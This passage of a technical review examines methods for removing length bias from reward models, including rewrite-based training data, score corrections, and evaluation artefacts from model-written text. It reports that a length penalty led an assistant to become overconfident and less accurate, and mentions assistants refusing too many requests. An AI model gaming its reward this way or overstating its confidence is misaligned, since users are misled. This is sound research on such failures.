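Bharadwaj and colleagues train on a much smaller scale. They take pairs from the Skywork data already used to train their reward models, have GPT-4o lengthen the rejected answer, and keep the longer version labeled as rejected. They use 1,000 such examples for length and train only small add-on weights, known as LoRA adapters.

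It is unclear how they found the 1,000 pairs. They say they select pairs in which neither answer shows the unwanted feature. But for length, their rule counts the longer answer in any pair as showing it, so only pairs of equal length would qualify.

| Recipe | Chosen | Rejected | Lengths | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | B | A′ | About equal | The scorer's choice at matched length |
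| Kim and colleagues | A | A″ | About equal | The instruction to change the content |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | A | A longer version of B | No target | The original dataset |

### Labels from a biased scorer

The new label on B and A′ records only the scorer's choice between them, including any mistakes that the rewriting caused. Kim and colleagues nevertheless call it a correction, reasoning that the scorer preferred A only for its length, so B must have the better content.

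The circularity is greatest for the reward model that starts from OpenLLaMA-3B, which is also the scorer. If it keeps the same scoring layer, training on the pairs of B and A′ can only widen gaps between answers it already ranks in that order.

The new labels also override the original ones. All 50,000 pairs came from the part of the dataset where annotators preferred the longer answer, so whenever the scorer first chose the longer answer and then flipped, the new label favours the content they had rejected. Some annotators probably did choose the longer answer for its content. Asking people to compare a few hundred pairs like A′ and B would show how often the scorer was right, and would cost little compared with the rest of the project.

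There is a further puzzle about why the recipe should work. Suppose a reward model's score is a judgement of content plus a bonus for length:

$$r(y) = q(y) + \lambda L(y)$$

If B and A′ have the same length, the bonus cancels and the gap between their scores is q(B) − q(A′). The training loss then gives no direct reason to change λ. A pair such as A and A′ would do so. If the two should tie, a natural loss is the squared gap between their scores:

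$$\big(r(A) - r(A')\big)^2 = \lambda^2\big(L(A) - L(A')\big)^2$$

This is smallest when λ is zero, assuming q is the same for both. Crome, a 2025 method for training reward models on model-written counterfactuals, includes pairs labelled as ties, which differ mainly in features that should not matter. Kim and colleagues do not train on A against A′. But a real network doesn't keep length and content in separate terms, so their training could still weaken the length preference indirectly, for example by overwriting much of what the model had learned.

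### A length preference removed

To test for length bias, Kim and colleagues took pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the shorter answer and the answers were at least two length bins apart. They also used RewardBench, where the model picks the better of two answers, and RewardBench2, where it picks the best of four. The baseline is an existing reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B. ODIN is an earlier method that gives a reward model two outputs, one for length and one for everything else.

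| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter | RewardBench | RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.9% | 48.6% | 25.0% |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, trained on rewrites | 50.8% | 48.6% | 27.8% |
| Baseline, adapters trained on rewrites | 24.8% | 49.7% | 28.8% |
| Baseline, fully retrained on rewrites | 49.3% | 50.6% | 27.6% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

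In the first column, the baseline picked the longer answer about three times in four, even though people had preferred the shorter one. After full retraining, the model picked each about equally often. Random guessing would give the same result, and every model in the table also scores close to chance on both benchmarks. Reward models can do far better on RewardBench. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two from 2024 that scored 73.6% and 79.8%.

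The results by RewardBench category are consistent with this. Full retraining lowered the baseline's accuracy on ordinary chat from 71.8% to 49.1% and raised its accuracy on safety from 33.4% to 52.9%. A preference for length could explain both original scores, since the better chat answer is often the longer one and the better safety answer is often a short refusal. Kim and colleagues call the new results more balanced across categories, but they are balanced because they are all near 50%.

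One encouraging exception was the 475 factuality prompts in RewardBench2, where accuracy rose from 36.4% to 46.1%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Training on answers with substituted facts may have helped. On the 183 maths prompts, though, accuracy fell from 35.0% to 24.4%.

The baseline's RewardBench2 average of 25.0% also looks wrong, because its five published category scores average 29.3%. The other four models' averages match their category scores. If 29.3% is correct, the baseline did slightly better than all three models trained on rewrites.

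Training only the adapters did not change the length preference. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limits of partial training. The result is also consistent with the idea that full retraining worked by erasing what the baseline had learned, including what made it do well on chat.

A better test would include pairs in which people preferred the much longer answer. If a model's accuracy is a when the shorter answer is better and b when the longer one is, then

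$$\text{ability} = \frac{a + b}{2} - 0.5, \qquad \text{length preference} = \frac{b - a}{2}$$

A model with a = 50% and b = 50% has no length preference and no ability. A model with 70% on both also has no length preference, but its ability is 20 points above chance. The test in the table reports only a, so a score above 50% could come from ability or from a preference for short answers.

### The assistants trained with these reward models

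The strongest evidence for the recipe comes from using the reward models to train a language model. Kim and colleagues trained OpenLLaMA-3B on example conversations, then trained it further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, against different reward models. They compared the resulting models on AlpacaEval, averaging scores over three runs.

| Assistant | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
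|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.0% | 25.7% | 2,061 |
| Trained with the baseline reward model | 19.0% | 28.5% | 2,048 |
| Trained with ODIN | 12.2% | 11.3% | 1,026 |
| Trained with a counterfactual reward model | 37.2% | 32.6% | 1,118 |
| Trained with the other counterfactual reward model | 36.1% | 30.7% | 1,072 |

The paper's main table and appendix are inconsistent about which counterfactual reward model produced which assistant, but the two assistants' results are so similar that the inconsistency hardly matters. Both wrote answers about half as long as the baseline assistant's and won slightly more often even before the length correction. The lowest raw win rate in any of their runs was 29.3%, just above the baseline's highest of 29.1%.

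Most of the gain in the length-controlled win rate comes from the length correction. The length-controlled rate rose by 17 to 18 points, while the raw rate rose by only 2 to 4. The correction can give too much credit to short answers, as Dubois and colleagues' own test with cut-off answers showed. The setup is also hard to interpret, because Kim and colleagues describe Llama 2 7B as both the opponent and the judge. When they replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B, the length-controlled win rate was 12.5% for both counterfactual assistants and 7.1% for the baseline. The raw rates were about 9.4% for the counterfactual assistants and 8.4% for the baseline.

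Surprisingly, reward models that scored near chance on RewardBench still produced a better assistant. Their ability to recognise facts may have helped, or training may have mainly taught the assistants to stop rambling. ODIN's assistant gave equally short answers and did much worse, which suggests that brevity alone is not enough, but its training setup was different. A useful control would be an assistant rewarded only for writing answers of about the same length. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone did nearly as well as a learned one, so this control could reproduce much of the improvement.

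### Choosing the shorter answer more often

Bharadwaj and colleagues retested their four reward models on the 89 length pairs with human votes. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time before training and 44.9% afterward, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The drop of 15.2 points has a 95% interval from 0.7 to 29.7.

Miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a model and the human majority disagree, fell by only 3.4 points. Its interval runs from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0, so it is unclear whether agreement with people improved. The intervals treat the results before and after training as separate samples, although the pairs were the same, so a paired analysis could give narrower intervals.

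After training, the models chose the shorter version more often, but there is little sign that they learned when it was better. If training moved 15.2% of choices from the longer version to the shorter one and none the other way, then about 9.3 points of those moves must have been towards the human majority and 5.9 away from it for miscalibration to fall by 3.4 points. That means 61% of the moves were improvements. Switching choices at random would have done nearly as well, because before training people disagreed with about 57% of the models' choices of a longer version.

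The same recipe worked better for other features. Miscalibration fell by 17.0 points for technical jargon and by 22.7 for vagueness, and neither interval includes zero. Length may be harder because the raters hardly agreed with each other about it.

Training on a mixture of 500 examples each for length, jargon and vagueness reduced the preference for longer versions to 45.2%, about as much as training on 1,000 length examples alone. Average RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not use any of these reward models to train an assistant. Because GPT-4o wrote the lengthened answers for both training and testing, the models may partly have learned to penalize signs of its rewriting.

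### Methods that leave the answers alone

Rc-BT, which Cai, Zhu and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026, changes the length request in the prompt and keeps the answer as it is, which rules out rewrite errors. For example, B has 62 words, so it should score higher when the prompt sets a maximum of 100 words than when it sets a minimum of 150. A program can check this label by counting words. However, most real prompts contain no length request, and a model could learn to follow such requests but still score longer answers higher when there are none.

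Fein and colleagues change the reward model's internal state. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. They subtract the average h of short answers from that of long answers to the same prompts, which gives a direction v for length. With v scaled to length 1, they remove it from every answer:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The model then computes its score from h′. This method needs no retraining or rewritten text, but it also removes any useful information that lies along the same direction.

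*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) corrects the reward scores directly by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length over many answers and subtracting that curve from the scores. Like the regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval, this method assumes that none of the relationship between reward and length reflects quality.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues tested these two corrections on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' maths experiment. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and each reward model scored them before and after the correction. The length-controlled win rates in the table compare the corrected model's highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the original model's. The correlations are between reward and length among answers to the same prompt.

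| Reward model | Original correlation | After removing the direction | After subtracting the curve | Win rate, direction | Win rate, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
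| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Removing the direction brought every correlation closer to zero and improved the picks of four models, though only slightly for three of them. Subtracting the curve made three of the five correlations negative and stronger than before. Subtracting the curve still looked successful by the usual measure, the average correlation across all prompts together, which fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

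The correlation between length and score can differ across all answers and within prompts because different prompts call for different lengths. Suppose essay prompts get long answers with high scores, and yes-or-no questions get short answers with low scores. A curve fitted to all the answers treats that difference in scores as an effect of length. Subtracting the curve then penalises longer answers to every prompt, even if the reward model never scored them higher than shorter answers to the same prompt. A developer should therefore measure the correlation within prompts, since training compares an assistant's answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

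These tests used different reward models from the two counterfactual recipes, so they can't show which approach is best.

### When the correction goes too far

Nothing in the data of Bharadwaj and colleagues limits how far training can lower λ. When the rejected answer is the longer one, lowering λ always widens the reward gap in favor of the chosen answer, even when λ is already negative. With more examples or more training, the models could have gone past the human rate of 33.7% and started to reject long answers that people like.

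Something similar may have happened with two other features. Before training, the models' preference for structured answers already matched people's, and their preference for agreeable answers was weaker than people's. Training reduced both preferences, and miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeableness. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, although neither rise is statistically clear. A simple precaution is to measure the human preference rate before training and to add pairs in which the chosen answer is lengthened but remains the chosen one, which pushes λ the other way.

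Reweighting the data can have the same effect. *Patterning in Practice* reweighted Skywork's preference pairs to make a reward model less dependent on style. Lamparth and colleagues report that accuracy on one set of easy safety comparisons fell by 44.1 points. The new weights had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful reply beat a short refusal.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish two causes of overcorrection. The developer applies only a fraction of the correction, such as a quarter, half or three quarters, and checks the quality of the resulting assistant each time. If some fraction improves on the original, the full correction was just too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing useful information along with the bias.

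### One bias in place of another

A correction that removes a length bias can also make a different fault worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They explain that training reinforces any feature that raises the assistant's reward. If length no longer raises it, training can reinforce other features instead, such as sounding confident.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent reward model, and subtracted a penalty for each token:

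$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

With λ = 8, an answer that is 50 tokens longer needs 4 extra points of reward to offset its length. The researchers trained assistants with three values of λ, using four runs for each, then tested them on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
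| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers by 17%, but the assistant also answered more TriviaQA questions incorrectly while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. The calibration error, which is the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.25 to 0.41. Without a penalty, all these measures stayed close to those of the original model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the changes. There was no clear change in how often the assistant gave up correct answers under pressure from the user.

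The experiment shows convincingly that a length penalty can do hidden damage. The evidence that the assistant swapped length for confidence is weaker, because stated confidence rose by only 4 points and most of the calibration error came from the fall in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that confident wording probably became a more important source of reward, since earlier studies found that reward models favour it and hedging takes extra words, but they did not test this directly. They used one assistant, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the 41% accuracy has a wide interval of 29% to 52%.

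They also used a penalty rather than a reward model trained on rewritten pairs. Whether Kim and colleagues' recipe has similar side effects is unknown, because they measured length and win rates but not confidence or factual accuracy. Their assistants' answers became about half as long, a much larger cut than 17%.

### Why tests on fixed data miss this

A benchmark such as RewardBench scores a reward model on existing answers, but an assistant trained with that reward model will write new ones, whose characteristics depend partly on the assistant. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on fixed data can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

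Their proof uses a simple model in which each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, all on the same scale. The original reward is the sum of the three, and the correction removes length from it. Let β be the strength of the rule that keeps the assistant close to its starting point, and let ρ be a correlation among the assistant's own answers before training. Compared with training on the original reward, training on the corrected one changes the average answer by

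$$\Delta\text{confidence} = -\frac{\rho(\text{length, confidence})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta\text{quality} = -\frac{\rho(\text{length, quality})}{\beta}$$

Suppose β = 1 and an assistant's longer answers tend to be less confident (ρ = −0.5) and better (ρ = 0.5). The correction then raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.5. For an assistant whose longer answers tend to be worse (ρ = −0.5), the same correction raises quality by 0.5. The reward model gets the same benchmark score in both cases, because only the assistant differs.

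### Checks on the trained assistant

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting preference training and found none that reported enough to show it had removed a bias without causing another problem. They recommend the following checks:

1. **Use the reward model.** Train an assistant with it for a short time, or have it pick the best of many answers, both before and after the correction. Then compare the quality of the results, using a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
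2. **Measure other features.** Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in the new answers. Formatting and hedging are also worth including.
3. **Try two assistants from different model families.** The formulas above show why one is not enough.
4. **Report the spread of the scores before and after.** Doubling every reward doesn't change any ranking, so accuracy stays the same, but it has the same effect on training as halving β. A correction that changes the spread can therefore change the assistant for reasons unrelated to length.
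5. **Repeat the correction with different data.** A correction fitted to human judgements may behave differently from one fitted to the judgements of a language model.

Picking the best of many answers is the easiest way to start, because it doesn't require training the assistant. But it tests the reward model less severely than reinforcement learning does. With 64 answers per prompt, the reward model can choose only among answers the assistant already writes, while reinforcement learning can move the assistant towards answers it would almost never have written before. These checks also cover only the features that someone thought to measure. In an earlier length-penalty experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the remaining problem was that assistants refused too many requests, which a test of confidence and sycophancy could easily miss.

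## How model-written text distorts reward-model evaluation

When GPT-4o lengthens an answer, it also makes the answer read more like its own writing. If a reward model gives higher scores to that style, it will score the longer version higher, and this will look like a preference for length. If it gives the style lower scores, that can hide a real preference for length. When a benchmark or training set takes its good answers from one source and its bad answers from another, differences in the sources' writing styles can also be mistaken for differences in quality.

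Double rewriting reduces the problem, but many comparisons, including those behind the flip ratio, set a rewrite against an answer that someone else wrote.

### Rewards and the style of particular models

Fein and colleagues tested whether rewards depend on which language model an answer sounds like. They first measured how predictable an answer y to a prompt x is for a language model m:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_t \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

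The sum adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to each token, and dividing by the answer's size in bytes makes long and short answers comparable. Some answers are predictable for every model, so the next step subtracts the median value from a panel of other models:

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p$$

A high Δs means the text is more typical of model m than of the rest of the panel. Fein and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between Δs and the reward for each of ten language models, using 4,800 answers written by 24 models. The table shows four of the ten models, and the last column averages the absolute values of all ten correlations.

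| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 | 0.10 |

The average correlation is only about 0.1, but every reward model has at least one with an absolute value of 0.2 or more. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that, of two random answers, the one more typical of the language model gets the higher reward about 53% of the time. A correlation of 0.37 would raise this to about 63%, more than the 60.1% preference for longer answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured.

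Reward models don't simply favour the language model they started from. Skywork-Qwen-8B has a correlation of 0.06 with its own base model, Qwen3-8B, and 0.17 with Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers therefore can't predict from model names which rewriter will be safe.

Fein and colleagues conclude that style contaminates the rewards, but their test doesn't hold quality fixed. Answers that sound like Qwen2.5-7B may simply be better than answers that sound like Llama 2, an older model. The early correlations between reward and length have the same weakness. A stronger test would compare the rewards for the same answers paraphrased by several models.

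Even so, all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, a plausible rewriter. If an experiment used Qwen2.5-7B to lengthen answers, the model's style alone could produce an apparent length bias. Fein and colleagues could not test GPT-4o, the most common rewriter in these studies, because the test requires token probabilities that they could not get from OpenAI's models.

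### Model-written passages in search

Research on search engines comes closer to separating a preference for model-written text from a preference for length. Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets, in which every human-written passage has a model-written counterpart meant to keep its meaning. They looked at the top five results for each query and calculated

$$\text{source preference} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,(2h_i - 1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1 + i)}$$

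where hᵢ is 1 if the passage at rank i is human-written and 0 if a model wrote it. The result is 1 if people wrote all five passages and −1 if a model did.

The five retrievers trained on large collections of passages that people had marked as relevant to a query all favoured model-written passages on all 14 datasets. The average was −0.105, which means that model-written passages received about 55% of the weight in the top five results. But the model-written passages were usually shorter than the human-written ones, and retrievers tend to favour short passages.

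To test whether shortness fully explained the preference, Huang and colleagues made new model-written versions that were longer on average than the human-written originals in every collection. If it did, the preference should have reversed. It stayed negative in 64 of the 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, although the average shrank to −0.047, or about 52% of the weight.

The original preference fell by about half in the length test, but the writer changed along with the length. Llama 2 wrote the shorter versions and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the longer ones. In a separate test on five of the datasets, replacing Llama 2's passages with ones by Qwen3-32B weakened the average preference from −0.123 to −0.091. Some of the fall in the length test could therefore come from the change of writer. The study shows convincingly that a preference for model-written text can persist despite a disadvantage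 in length, but it does not show how much length and model authorship each contribute.

Retrievers judge relevance, so reward models may respond differently to the same traces. The retrievers' preference for model-written text also came from their training. The retriever SimCSE strongly favoured human-written passages on one dataset (+0.384), but after training on that dataset's relevance labels it slightly favoured model-written ones (−0.053).

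### When one model family writes, checks and judges

A researcher might use one GPT model to rewrite answers, another to verify them and a third to judge them. The verifier may miss additions that GPT models often make, and the judge may give higher scores to phrasing typical of GPT models. The three steps would seem to confirm one another even though they share the same fault. He et al., for example, checked GPT-5-mini's ratings of its own rewrites against ratings from GPT-4.1-mini, another OpenAI model.

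Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is hard to measure because a strong judge's answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting reliable reference judgements from the scores a judge gives its own answers. Some bias remained, including in reasoning models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) instead proposes comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Without that baseline, ordinary mistakes on hard questions can look like self-preference.

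Recent results differ on whether LLM judges favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) finds that several strong judges do, even though they can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared when they hid who had produced each output. Adding labels such as "self" and "other" shifted the scores, even when the labels were false.

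These findings are compatible because the judges that Chae and colleagues tested were scoring selections instead of written answers. A selection has little or no prose style, so once the label is removed, the judge has few clues about its source. A length experiment should also hide from the judge which text is the rewrite, but the wording can still reveal it.

A judge can also favour a model that learned from its writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these students against one another. If W(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to judge i's student, the leakage score for judges i and j is

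$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i) - \bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W(j,j) - \bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right]$$

where each W̄ is a student's average win rate from the two judges. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge's student 40%, the score is 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when the students started from Mistral-7B. It was lower when the judges were less closely related to the models that wrote the training data.

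| Model that wrote the data, and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no effect as a pair (−0.1%), and both high-scoring pairs included Gemini. The formula measures disagreement between two judges and can't show which is biased, so Gemini's judgements alone might account for much of the result.

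There is better evidence that the traces exist. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to recognise their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. But BERT, a much smaller model, learned to identify which of the three students wrote an answer with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. A judge may therefore respond to a student's style even when it can't identify which student wrote the answer.

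Paraphrasing answers with a neutral model does not reliably remove a judge's bias towards related student models. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But on comparisons that people had also judged, paraphrasing slightly increased GPT-4's bias, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points. It's safer to choose a writer, verifier and judge from three different developers, repeat part of the experiment with the roles swapped, and compare the results with human judgements.

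### A benchmark with human solutions on one side

An answer's source can reveal its label even if no answers have been rewritten. In the maths pairs of *RewardBench* (2024), the chosen answers are reference solutions and the rejected ones are wrong solutions from a version of GPT-4. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out that the two kinds of solution look different, so a reward model can pick the right one without checking the maths.

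*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human-written solutions average 218.9 tokens, because people often skip steps, while the machine-written solutions average 407.1. A reward model that prefers short answers would therefore appear to be good at maths on this benchmark, although the same preference is a fault elsewhere.

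RewardMATH, which replaces the original pairs, compares one correct solution that GPT-4 has rewritten with nine wrong solutions from various models. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, reports that accuracy exceeds 95% on the original pairs, but that most reward models score about 30% or lower on RewardMATH. These figures exaggerate the problem, because on RewardMATH the correct solution must beat all nine wrong ones. A model that won 87.5% of independent comparisons would win all nine only 30% of the time. The nine comparisons aren't independent, because they share one correct solution, so a model that scored 30% probably won fewer than 87.5% of them. Even so, the stricter rule must explain part of the drop.

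The change in rankings is more convincing than the drop in scores. The RewardMATH project page describes a small reward model that ranked near the top on RewardBench but scored lower on RewardMATH than the model in last place on RewardBench. A stricter rule lowers every model's score, but it should not normally reverse an order like that.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) also tested which kind of benchmark best predicts how a reward model behaves in use. They had 14 reward models pick the best of up to 1,024 maths solutions and measured how far the rewards drifted from actual accuracy. The table shows how much of the variation in this drift each benchmark design explained, for solutions by one of two language models.

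| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | GPT-4 without training on human feedback | 3% |
| Human-written | One from a random model | 25% |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4 without training on human feedback | 18% |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 82% |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 89% |

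Rewriting the correct solutions raised the figure from 25% to 82% when the incorrect ones came from random models, so rewriting can remove an artefact as well as create one. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only 14 reward models. The rewriting also changed the solutions' length and level of detail as well as their style.

Using GPT-4o to rewrite the correct solutions also introduces a new cue, because a reward model can then recognize them by GPT-4o's style. Taking both correct and wrong answers from many models avoids this. So does having GPT-4o write both, as in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. But a design of that kind explained only 41% of the variation, perhaps because answers from one model are too similar to represent those a reward model scores in practice.

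### Rewritten text as the losing answer

Training data built from rewrites can have the same fault. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen only the rejected answer, so the rewritten text is the rejected answer in every new pair. The same is true of every pair of A and A″ that Kim, Oh and Lee built. A reward model could fit all these pairs by scoring rewritten text lower, without learning anything about length or content. This is an inference from how the pairs were built, not a finding from either study.

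Some of Kim, Oh and Lee's other pairs push the other way. When lengthening B reverses the scorer's choice, the rewritten B′ becomes the chosen answer over A. When shortening A reverses it, the rewritten A′ loses to B. If q is the share of these content-fixed pairs in which the rewrite wins, then the share of all pairs in which it loses is

$$\frac{213{,}699 + (1 - q) \times 198{,}778}{412{,}477}$$

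With q = 0.5, the rewrite loses 76% of the time. Even with q = 1, it would lose 52% of the time, so the other pairs can weaken the cue but not fully offset it.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the distortion. If a reward model could detect only which answer was the rewrite, and the rewrite lost a share p of the time, the best-fitting penalty for rewritten text would be log(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.76, that is about 1.15 points, nearly as much as the 1.2 points that A lost in the bread example when it became shorter. For p = 1, as in the recipe of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the penalty has no upper limit, and only the amount of training limits its size.

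Their test would not detect a general penalty for GPT-4o's writing, because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions in each test pair and the penalty would cancel out. But a penalty for the way GPT-4o pads answers could explain part of the fall in the preference for longer versions after training, and that penalty might not carry over to padding by people or other models.

A similar cue may explain Kim, Oh and Lee's most encouraging result, the rise in accuracy on factual questions. They trained their reward model to reject answers in which GPT-4o-mini had replaced facts. The factual questions come from *RewardBench 2* (2025), where some answers were written by models that were told to make subtle factual errors. The reward model may have learned to recognise either false statements or the way answers sound when a model inserts an error on purpose. Testing it only on errors that models made without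 being told to would help show which.

Huang and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence that such cues matter. They trained retrievers on the same relevant passages but varied where the irrelevant ones came from. When the irrelevant passages included some from the general collection, which tend to be less fluent, the average source preference was −0.097. When they came only from passages relevant to other queries, the relevant and irrelevant passages were similarly polished, and the preference fell to −0.023. It was also −0.023 when the researchers picked the most confusing passages from that pool, so the difficulty of the examples was not the cause. Search quality fell slightly, from 0.493 to 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

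### Separating length from rewriting

A same-length paraphrase that keeps the original's claims, tone and format is the most useful control, and it is also necessary for flip ratios. If rewriting itself has no effect, a reward model should score these paraphrases above the originals about half the time.

Suppose the paraphrases win 56% of the time and lengthened versions of the same answers win 62%. Without the paraphrases as a control, length seems to raise the win rate 12 points above an even split. Paraphrasing alone accounts for 6 of those points, which leaves about 6 for length. The control can also reverse a result. If shortened versions win 53% of the time, the reward model seems to favour short answers, but shortening has lowered their win rate by 3 points compared with the paraphrases.

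Estimating a difference between two percentages takes a larger sample than estimating a single percentage with the same precision. With 400 answers in each condition, the 6-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so the effect of length could be zero. With 2,000, the margin is about 3 points. Using the same answers in both conditions usually makes the estimate somewhat more precise.

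The subtraction works only if lengthening and paraphrasing leave equally strong traces of the rewriter. Lengthening may leave stronger ones, because padding B to the length of A adds about 145 words written entirely by the rewriter. Comparing the longer version directly with the paraphrase therefore helps as well.

Using several rewriters can show whether the result depends on one model's style. In this invented example, the raw preference for longer versions varies much more between rewriters than the preference that remains after subtracting the effect of paraphrasing.

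| Rewriter | Paraphrase beats original | Longer version beats original | Left for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 62% | 6 points |
| Second | 47% | 54% | 7 points |
| Third | 51% | 56% | 5 points |

If the last column varied as much as the raw figures, it would be wrong to report a single effect of length. The rewriters would probably be changing the content in different ways, and the researcher should read samples from each.

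Training data should include rewrites among both the chosen and the rejected answers. The simplest way is to paraphrase the chosen answer whenever the rejected one has been rewritten, using the same rewriter for both. Wu and colleagues go further by training reward models to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. This roughly halved the drop in accuracy that their edits caused on a hard set of chat comparisons. When they used these reward models to improve an assistant's answers, the results beat those obtained with a standard reward model up to 59% of the time. But if a paraphrase accidentally drops a claim, this training pushes the reward model to score both versions alike despite the omission, so the paraphrases need checking too.

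A small classifier can show whether rewritten answers still contain a cue to their labels. It reads one answer at a time, without the prompt or the other answer, and predicts whether that answer was chosen or rejected. Both answers to a prompt must go in the same set, either training or test, so that the classifier can't use the topic to predict the label. Its accuracy may exceed 50% even without a cue from rewriting, because some bad answers are recognisable on their own. If it scores 58% on the original pairs and 75% on the rewritten ones, the increase suggests that rewriting has made the labels easier to predict. Running it again on answers cut to the same number of words shows whether it relies on more than length.

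Finally, people should write the longer and shorter versions for a few hundred answers without using a language model. At the $0.65 per edit that Kaushik and colleagues paid, 300 edits would cost $195, though careful work on long answers would cost more today. Human edits will also leave traces, since BERT could identify the edited film reviews from that study 77.3% of the time, but human editors are unlikely to share GPT-4o's particular habits. If the measured effect of length is 6 points with model-written versions and close to zero with human-written ones, the rewriter is a more likely cause than length.
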